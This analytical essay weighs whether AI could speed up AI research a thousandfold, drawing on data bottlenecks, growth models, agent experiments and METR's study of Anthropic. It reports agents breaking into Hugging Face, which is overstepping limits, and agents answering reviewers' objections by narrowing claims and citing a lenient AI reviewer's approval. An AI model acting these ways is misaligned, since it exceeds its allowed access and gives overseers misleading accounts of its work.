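He doesn't think either problem would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose an explosion would take four months to get from human-level AI to somewhat better AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If poor data makes each step 50 per cent longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, which is still much shorter.

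This holds as long as missing data lengthens each step by about the same proportion. In this example, missing data makes the first step one and a half times as long, and it would have to make the second six times as long for the two steps to take the same time, so the argument is robust. It is much less robust if the acceleration was weak to begin with. If the steps would have taken 4 months and 3.6 months with no missing data, an increase in the delay from 50 to 67 per cent is enough to cancel the acceleration. The delay might well increase, because grading work gets harder as the work moves further beyond what anybody understands. Davidson would reply that the difficulty could also fall. If data has been getting harder to improve as models approached the level of experts, the historical trend already includes some of the slowdown, which might end once models pass that level.

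He would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long. He gives no calculation for this, and it is best read as a judgement he reached after looking for strong bottlenecks and not finding them. Doubling the time would cut an average multiplier of 2,000 to 1,000. On his view, then, data doesn't rule out a thousandfold speedup, although a forecast that only just reaches 1,000 would fall short after such a delay.

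One reader of the note thought that an explosion might be difficult or impossible until models learn as efficiently as people. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, and researchers can acquire it in time only if they learn from few examples. If that is right, the paradigm tax applies to research taste, the skill that is supposed to make up for a shortage of chips.

### Skills that leave no record

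Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, makes the opposing case in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves in isolation to get very high test scores without becoming correspondingly good at the abilities the tests are meant to measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Reed argues that people need practice to get good at most things, and that AI models seem to be no exception. They have become good at what companies gave them to practise. For most jobs, the available text consists of advice and commentary, with no step-by-step record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary rather than games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the finished work.

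The usual reply is that better algorithms will need less data. Reed answers that greater efficiency doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has data on which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's army. He is also unimpressed by progress so far, because much of the improvement in training seems to have come from better data. Davidson partly agrees, saying it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become.

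Reed sees two obstacles to the company simulating the missing practice. First, an AI system that doesn't yet understand a job can't tell whether it is getting better at it. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that one benchmark's automatic graders accept. Second, some of the information doesn't exist until people act. Customers reveal what they want when they choose between real products, and even a very good simulator can't supply the result in advance. He admits that the second point is more speculative.

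Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports similar doubts from people who work with this kind of data. Peter McIntyre's company builds practice tasks for several leading AI companies. Some of these tasks train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, and he can hire only a limited number of the specialists who know how to attack a model. He warned that going too fast would "just produce slop". The article also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's comparison of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which have taken decades because each round of learning on real roads has to be safe.

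### Learning algorithms and trained networks

Davidson accepts that trained networks often do badly outside the tasks they trained on, but he argues that the procedure that trains them is much more adaptable. A network trained on chess can't play Go, yet AlphaZero's method can learn either game. The transformer was designed for text but also works for sound, images and controlling robots. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, yet people can learn string theory.

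An AI company could therefore develop a better learning method using tasks that run inside its data centre. It would develop the method on mathematics and programming, then test it on unfamiliar accounting software, video games and awkward government computer systems. If a model using the method learned all of these quickly, it would probably learn a new office job quickly too. The company could check this on a few real jobs and revise the method if the model failed.

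The examples support his view on transfer, but they don't answer Reed's main objection. AlphaZero could learn chess and Go because the rules provided unlimited practice with a definite result for each game. It would have been useless in a game that nobody could simulate. Even a learning method that works everywhere needs something to learn from, and people learn their jobs from years of contact with colleagues, customers and machines.

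The two positions are closer than they sound, because Davidson also thinks that AI systems will need real data for real jobs, though he expects them to need about as much as a person does. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a company could easily record 20 hours of driving. Reed replies that researchers in an isolated data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best without a realistic set of problems to test it on. Davidson's wide range of digital tasks partly answers this objection, but it covers skills that produce immediate results on a computer much better than it covers negotiation or management, where a decision may look wise for months before it fails.

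If models need 100,000 to a million times as much text as people, matching human sample efficiency would take about 17 to 20 doublings. If sample efficiency doubled every six months, as the compute efficiency of training recently has, this would take eight to ten years at the ordinary pace of research, or three or four days if research ran 1,000 times faster. But nobody has shown that sample efficiency improves at anything like that rate, and the paradigm tax applies before research is that fast.

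### Four months at a thousandfold pace

Davidson gives an example of how quickly people could supply data if everybody cooperated. If a thousand people in the same job recorded their screens and wore cameras on their heads for four months, the AI company would have recordings of roughly 300 years of experience.

In four months, a company whose research runs 1,000 times faster than it would without AI ordinarily makes as much progress as it would in 333 years without AI. If the research can't continue until the recordings are ready, a four-month wait therefore greatly lowers the average multiplier. The table assumes that research stops completely during each four-month wait and otherwise runs at 1,000 times its old pace.

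| One four-month wait for every | Average multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 year of ordinary progress | 3 |
| 10 years | 29 |
| 100 years | about 230 |
| 1,000 years | 750 |

More people would shorten the wait. Ten thousand of them could record the same amount in 12 days, and a million could do it in three hours. A large group can quickly supply many examples of short tasks, such as answering a customer's letter. But nobody can record a four-month project in three hours. When the useful data is how a long project turns out, the company has to wait until the project ends, however many people take part.

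Companies' current method of building tasks for reinforcement learning would also be too slow. According to Mechanize, which supplies such tasks, an engineer spends about a week turning a single failure of a current model into a practice task. If research ran at 1,000 times the ordinary pace, that week would contain 19 years of progress at the ordinary rate. Hiring more engineers wouldn't help much, because by the time each one finished a task, the company would have long since replaced the model it was designed for.

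These waits differ from the delays in Davidson's own estimate, where AI systems make the data and a 50 per cent handicap stays at 50 per cent because the work speeds up as they do. Work that takes a person four months still takes four months, however fast the AI systems become. Data from people could therefore be a minor nuisance when research is running three times faster and a severe limit when it is running 1,000 times faster. Even if data would at most double the length of an explosion, that estimate assumes that hardly any step late in it has to wait for people. Depending on what the data is for, the research could continue on other problems while the cameras are running.

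### Data for AI research and data for other jobs

Davidson's thousand people record ordinary jobs *after* an explosion, when AI research is already far beyond the human level. He divides the future into three phases, each with a different data problem.

He thinks serious data limits are plausible in the first phase, the automation of AI research. There is plenty of data on coding but little on how good researchers choose experiments. If reinforcement learning continues to teach narrow skills, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the work. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that AI 2027 overlooks this problem, because its superhuman coder has to reason reliably over months-long projects, on which there is little suitable data. A data shortage in this phase would postpone the explosion, which could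 still be fast or slow once it began.

In the second phase, the explosion itself, the company has an advantage in AI research that it has in no other field, because it does the research itself. It can watch its systems fail, set new exercises and try the results in real use, and its experts are on site for as long as they can still help. Much of the missing information is about which ideas work, and the company can learn that from experiments. Those experiments need chips, so a shortage of data for AI research is partly a shortage of chips, and the limits on experiments apply to it.

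Reed doubts that this is enough. He told Transformer that AI research also includes coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips, and that much of the knowledge this takes exists only in people's heads. Even if everyone at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wore a camera and explained their work, he thinks the first months of recordings would fail and the frictions would add up to several years. Chip production is a poor example for a software explosion, which by definition uses roughly the chips that already exist. The clusters are a better example, because somebody has to keep them running throughout.

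The third phase is the spread of AI to the rest of the economy. Reed's argument is most convincing here, and even Davidson expects the data to be missing at first. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. His main doubt is whether companies would share their data, since it often protects them from competitors.

Davidson illustrates the problem with three invented firms that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the firm that held out takes $4 of that because everybody depends on it. Each firm would therefore like to be the one that refuses. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is, and expects exclusive contracts to solve much of the problem, but the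 example shows how a very profitable exchange could fail even when everyone acts rationally.

A company could in principle reach a thousandfold speedup in the second phase without any of this data, if the speedup counts only progress in making AI systems better at AI research. The multiplier of 2,000 in AI 2027, however, belongs to its last milestone, which covers *every* cognitive task and arrives one month after the superintelligent researcher. One month is too short for even one four-month recording, so the scenario requires AI systems that can learn medicine, management and diplomacy almost entirely from data that already exists or that they make themselves.

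## What happens when AI systems lag on a few research tasks?

An AI system can beat experts at most parts of a job and still fail at others that the experts find no harder. People in the field call this a jagged frontier. Companies can train a model well on tasks that come up often and have results a computer can score. Models tend to lag on rare tasks, on specialised tasks that few people have written about, and on tasks where nobody can say exactly what a good result is. In AI research, a model might debug a training program faster than any engineer and then spend a day running an experiment that can't answer the research question.

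People have to do whatever the models can't, at the same speed as before. If research is moving at 1,000 times its ordinary pace and has to stop for an hour while an expert reviews a result, the company loses 1,000 hours of ordinary progress, or about six weeks. If the result arrives in the evening and the expert reads it 16 hours later, the next morning, the company loses nearly two years of ordinary progress.

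The loss of speed depends on how often research has to stop. If it stops for an hour for every week's worth of ordinary progress, the average multiplier falls from 1,000 to about 144, but it stays near 900 if the hour's stop comes only once for every year's worth.

Hiring more reviewers helps only if other people are able to do the reviewing. Suppose that only three people at the company can judge whether a new method is ready for the largest training run, and that a year of progress normally takes 30 hours of their combined time. If research goes a thousand times faster, the company has to make that progress in 8.8 hours. Even without breaks, the three reviewers can work a total of only 26 hours in that time, which is less than the 30 they need.

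### A growth model with human-only tasks

Most growth models of research add up all research labour into one number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead divides research into tasks. AI systems can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest.

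L is the number of human researchers. X is the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers, that the company gets from its inference compute. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. The elasticity σ, which here applies to tasks, is therefore below 1. If the company assigns people and AI systems to tasks as productively as it can, and AI labour is plentiful enough for all the people to work on the human-only tasks, the amount of research is

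R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Now let AI labour become so cheap that X grows without limit. As in the CES formula for compute and labour, the term for the abundant input vanishes, and R approaches

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The formula no longer contains X. Once AI labour is abundant, making it even cheaper doesn't raise the ceiling, and only more people or a smaller human-only share can. The table gives the amount of research as a multiple of what the staff could do without AI. It uses Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, and also σ = 0, where more work on one task can't make up for less on another and the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

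| Human-only share of tasks | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 | Research at σ = 0.61 with AI labour worth 1,000 times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 5 | 62 | 52 |
| 10% | 10 | 370 | 210 |
| 5% | 20 | 2,200 | 510 |
| 1% | 100 | 130,000 | 960 |

When people are needed for only a tenth of the tasks, all of them can work on that tenth, which multiplies research by 10. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the remaining shortage of human work and multiplies research by another 37. Research can then increase a thousandfold if nearly 7 per cent of tasks still need people, whereas at σ = 0 that share has to fall to 0.1 per cent. Nobody has measured σ for the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation and allows for values from 0 to 0.83.

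The human-only share needn't stay where it is, because better AI can do more of the tasks. Let A be the level of AI technology. The model has one parameter, μ, for how fast better technology shrinks the human-only share, and another, η, for how fast it cheapens AI labour:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

X = cZA^η

Z is the fixed stock of inference compute and c is a constant. Technology grows at the rate δR^λ/A^β, where δ is another constant. The parameter λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find.

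Because R can't exceed its ceiling, which is now L × A^(μ/(1−σ)), the growth rate can't exceed

δ L^λ A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β)

If the exponent of A is negative, this limit falls towards zero as technology improves, however large η is. Making AI labour less expensive can't sustain progress if the human-only share shrinks too slowly. An explosion therefore requires λμ > (1 − σ)β. It also requires λη > β, because R can't exceed the total labour of people and AI systems together. If AI systems learn new tasks but cost as much to run as before, the company only spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Together, the two conditions are sufficient for an explosion in the model.

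Tadepalli turns each condition into a return on research, which has to exceed 1 for the condition to hold. He estimates a return of 3.45 for the shrinking human-only share (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for cheaper AI labour (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations, though he declines to treat that figure as the probability of an explosion. The return from cheaper AI labour is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, so on these figures human-only tasks are the smaller obstacle to acceleration. Even at σ = 0, his central inputs give a return of about 1.35 for the human-only share.

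That conclusion depends on how Tadepalli measures the human-only share. There is no public list of research tasks, so he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. He assumes a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Given how long the tasks in METR's tests take people, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so the human-only share would fall tenfold in about 11 months.

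This assumption fails when AI abilities are uneven across tasks. Once the horizon passes ten minutes, the calculation counts every ten-minute decision as automated, even one that no AI system can make. The estimate is reasonable for tasks that are hard mainly because they are long, but it could badly overstate progress on rare and poorly specified ones. The model also can represent AI systems that choose research directions better than any person only as cheaper labour on that task, and it always leaves people some share of the work. It therefore can't describe full automation, the source of the largest forecast multipliers.

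### Six days on an unpublished research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines which tasks remain by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Other researchers had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is seeing data too different from its training data.

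Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credits for GPU experiments, and full use of the web and a virtual computer. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which was too pessimistic.

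The papers were nevertheless bad. On a scale from 1 to 6, one scored 2, a rejection, and the other scored 1, a strong rejection. The agent with the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on weak evidence, and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it had looked for didn't exist. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had 110 hours left before the original deadline but never went back to look for a better approach. Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and both used less than half of their token budget.

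The agents also had AI reviewers. An agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later did, but it listed the fatal ones alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they should have redesigned the study.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the first setup had caused the failure. Unlike the first agent, this one found a dataset with real changes in the data, but it otherwise failed in much the same way. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

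Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the study's leaders are publicly sceptical of runaway self-improvement, which they disclose, and co-author Steve Newman made the Amdahl's law objection to AI 2027. Bias can't easily explain verdicts this clear. It's uncertain, though, how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions like the NeurIPS ones, which came with no score to improve, and how much comes from raising well-defined scores, which newer models already do well, as the TasteVal results showed.

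The mistakes look like ones an experienced researcher could have corrected with a few remarks, such as telling the agent to find real data or start again, though the study didn't test this. At today's pace, an hour of such advice would be well worth the time, but at a thousand times that pace, research could not stop for it very often.

### How much of the work still needs people?

People often step in when agents do research inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of agent activity for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

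The figure doesn't show how long the interventions took. A six-hour task that runs 1,000 times faster has to finish in about 22 seconds, so even a one-line correction would use up most of the time. With a tenfold speedup, the same task could take 36 minutes, enough for a fairly long conversation. The current rate of intervention is therefore compatible with a tenfold speedup but not a thousandfold one. Success rates also rose between January and July, so the rate of intervention may fall.

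OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work. Every category had grown since January, including technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. This is partly because a plan takes fewer words than the code that carries it out. The company says separately that people still set its priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks.

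Anthropic has tried to count such tasks. According to Tadepalli, the company's staff sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of this research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The sharp rise counts against the expectation that automation would stall at coding. But the company publishes only totals, so outsiders can't tell which tasks are furthest behind. Those tasks limit how much AI can speed up research, and outsiders would learn little about them even if the total reached 99 per cent.

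### Human review of code

Code review is the best-documented case of people slowing down work that AI has sped up. Traditionally, another programmer reads each proposed change before it goes into the shared code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and that the company described this as an example of Amdahl's law.

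*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar bottleneck at a medium-sized software company that isn't an AI laboratory. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

Each active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month before the order to 44.3 in April 2026. The total tripled because the workforce also grew. The number of people reviewing the changes rose by only half, so each of them had twice as many to review. The company coped by letting software do much of the reviewing:

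| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| With written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Changes written by AI took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from the first human review to approval or closure. But developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and there was no sign of a surge in repairs after AI-written changes were merged. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, though their measures would miss hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain.

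The queue did limit the company, but only while the company required human review. This supports the optimists more than the sceptics. Still, output per developer had only doubled. If the number of pull requests grew 1,000-fold and the same reviewers read just one in every hundred, they would have about 11 times as many to read as before the order.

Human reviewers also seem to be checking code less closely in AI research itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories for AI research, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests a quarter. Human reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. The rate fell even for changes with no detectable sign of AI, so reviewers may have less time for all changes.

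Some companies have ruled out human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that one company, StrongDM, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers hold that people must stay accountable at every step. Both sides seem to agree that people can't carefully read all the code at the speed agents now write it.

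### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects frictions like these to make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. He accepts that AI models will become central to building their successors and that there will be a year or more of rapid progress. But he doubts that each generation will bring a larger improvement than the one before, with no efficiency lost along the way.

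His main reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a model's prediction error or raising a single test score, but a model that scores better isn't always more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, he thinks more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at anything else. He also expects more duplicated work as companies put more agents on a problem, and more difficulty as the systems they build become more complex.

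The NeurIPS experiment supports Lambert on narrowness, but the rest of his argument lacks numbers. Tadepalli's model already includes duplicated work, ideas that get harder to find and tasks that AI can't do, and progress in it can still accelerate if the returns are high enough. To show that self-improvement will weaken, Lambert would have to estimate both the losses and the gains and show that the losses are larger.

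He needs to show much less to cast doubt on a 1,000-fold speedup, because ordinary diminishing returns from adding agents could keep the speedup far smaller than that even as research accelerated.

### Ways around a lagging task

Developers could train models on the tasks they do badly. This is a plausible fix for tasks that come up often and where it is clear within hours whether an attempt worked. Troubleshooting seems to be one of them. OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

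A quick fix for the lag is less credible when the task is a decision that a company makes twice a year and can judge only months later, such as which design to use for its largest training run. There are few past cases to learn from, and practice data for missing skills takes time to make. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* adds that AI companies are already trying harder to automate their own research than anything else, so if models still lag on part of that job, neglect probably isn't the reason. Nobody should count on easy gains, though better AI researchers may find training methods that people have missed.

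A company could also replace one expert attempt with many cheap attempts by an AI agent. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, 300 independent attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. This works well when a computer can recognise a solution, such as a proof or a faster program. If a person has to spend ten minutes reviewing each attempt, reviewing all 300 takes 50 hours. An automatic check can reduce that work, but even if it makes few mistakes, many of the attempts it passes can be bad. Suppose it passes every good attempt and one bad attempt in a hundred. If 1 per cent of attempts are good, about half of those it passes will be bad. If only one in a thousand is good, about ten in eleven will be bad.

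The attempts also have to fail in different ways. In the NeurIPS experiment, the same weaknesses appeared in all five runs, including two early trials, and with models from two companies. More copies of the agents would probably have produced more papers with too little data. Only the agents' labour is cheap, so if each attempt needs a large training run, a company with a fixed stock of chips can't run hundreds of them.

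A company could plausibly automate the checking of routine code, where tests catch many errors and it can undo a bad change. Automated checking may also become possible for research papers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI systems can judge research better than they can do it, a company could use those judgements as a reward in training. But both papers in their study deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its verdict in their final reports. An automatic judge of research must recognise good work as well as bad, and nobody has yet shown that one can do so on open-ended questions.

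Finally, the company can drop the task. Both NeurIPS papers exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified them at the conference but wouldn't matter to a company that only wants the result. Tidy figures, status meetings and explanations for colleagues may matter much less once AI systems do most of the work. Dropping a task works poorly when its result determines what to do next, because the company would then have to guess.

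An AI company can sometimes postpone a task and work on something else. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning with models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models, presumably for work that OpenAI had considered less valuable before the restriction.

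People also keep some tasks because they want control over the outcome. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it improved its safeguards. If research moved a thousand times faster, two weeks would be enough for 38 years of progress at the ordinary pace. A company could avoid the delay by handing such decisions to AI systems, but a mistake by those systems could then spread through years' worth of research before anyone noticed.

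## How much of the speedup of individual work has reached overall progress so far?

If chips, data and tasks that only humans can do are holding research back, AI should speed up researchers' own work much more than it speeds up the improvement of models. That seems to be happening at Anthropic, where staff say that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, while the nonprofit evaluator METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures are uncertain, but the staff's is much less reliable.

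### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

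METR had reasons to expect little acceleration. Ideas get harder to find, and much of AI progress comes from growth in compute, so a large increase in the overall pace would take a remarkable increase in everything else. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project came to think that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and the team still disagreed somewhat.

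Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which are directly relevant to how far the speedup could go. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. During this period of contact, Anthropic offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

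ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter either, since METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

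### A capability index rising 1.9 times as fast

The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that the original index combines many benchmarks into one score for comparing models' general capability. Anthropic hasn't clearly explained how its version differs. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that the AECI gives more weight to coding and multi-step tasks, while Epoch's index gives more weight to hard mathematics.

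METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points on the AECI 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

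The unreleased models matter because a single jump can look like a faster trend. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors in spring 2026. thezvi argues that, with internal models included, the results can't be read as one large step followed by progress at the old pace, though he concedes that this is a reasonable reading of the public models alone. A one-off jump would have little bearing on how fast research can go, since a company can't count on another.

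The estimate is more uncertain than its interval suggests. METR repeated the calculation with other reasonable choices of data and method, and Bot Mutiny gives the resulting range as 1.1 to 2.9, the low end of which would mean hardly any acceleration.

When METR ran the calculation with models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains and make 1.4 the better estimate. Another is that rival companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to the pace of real progress and 1.9 the better estimate.

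The lower figure, 1.4 for all developers, is consistent with both some catching up by Anthropic and some real acceleration. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already found, without any help from AI, and METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But catching up doesn't make the frontier advance faster, so if it were the whole explanation, the figure for all developers should be close to 1.

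The index may also mislead because it consists of tasks with answers that are easy to grade. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so scores could rise twice as fast while a model's judgement about research directions improved at the old rate. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. It also points out that the index could err in the other direction, since its growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. And as models approach full marks on the older benchmarks, further improvement hardly raises their scores.

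### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. METR is confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's training runs kept growing, but no faster than before.

Additional chips for experiments could also have contributed to the acceleration. The company has been buying them, and excluding *training* compute doesn't rule out Tadepalli's argument that research compute explains much of the acceleration. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI now accounts for most of it. Its guess is about 80 per cent. The reasons for that guess are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how METR separated AI's contribution from that of the additional chips.

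The guess lets us convert METR's figure, which compares two periods, into a progress multiplier. Suppose the earlier rate of progress was 1 and the present rate is 2. If AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would progress at a rate of 1.2 without it. The multiplier is then 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. It would be somewhat higher if AI had already contributed to progress in the earlier period.

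AI still mostly assists people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life". So the doubling came while people were still directing the work. METR's report is therefore little evidence of how large the speedup could get once AI needs no direction, but it is evidence against the view that not much would happen until then.

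METR saw no more sign of a significant limit from algorithms or data over the next 12 months than from compute. It isn't confident about any of them, because its understanding changed several times as it got more detailed information. Even if it is right, an input that lasts through a year at twice the unaided pace could run out within a day at 1,000 times the unaided pace.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

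Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling that AI has plausibly caused. Cotra points out that the version in force since July 2026 also counts a doubling that the company only expects.

In August Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests of research ability were beginning to saturate. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

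METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

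By early November, Anthropic had changed its wording. It wrote in its investor prospectus, as quoted by Cotra, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold, based on the public report and the policy. McCandlish took no position on this in his statement, but he promised a report within weeks on the company's own analysis of its speed and where it stands relative to the policy.

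The available measurements can't settle whether progress has reached the policy's threshold of a doubling. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to both sides of 2. METR also compares recent progress with the rate of a particular period, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, which may have been higher. And the policy concerns overall capabilities, while the index covers well-specified tasks. Other conditions make the threshold easier to meet, since Anthropic only has to expect a doubling and the link to AI only has to be plausible. Whether the multiplier is 1.9 or 2.1 matters for the company's obligations, but the two values are practically the same evidence about how much of the speedup of individual work reaches overall progress.

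### Twelve times as productive

The Indian Express reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack and from interviews.

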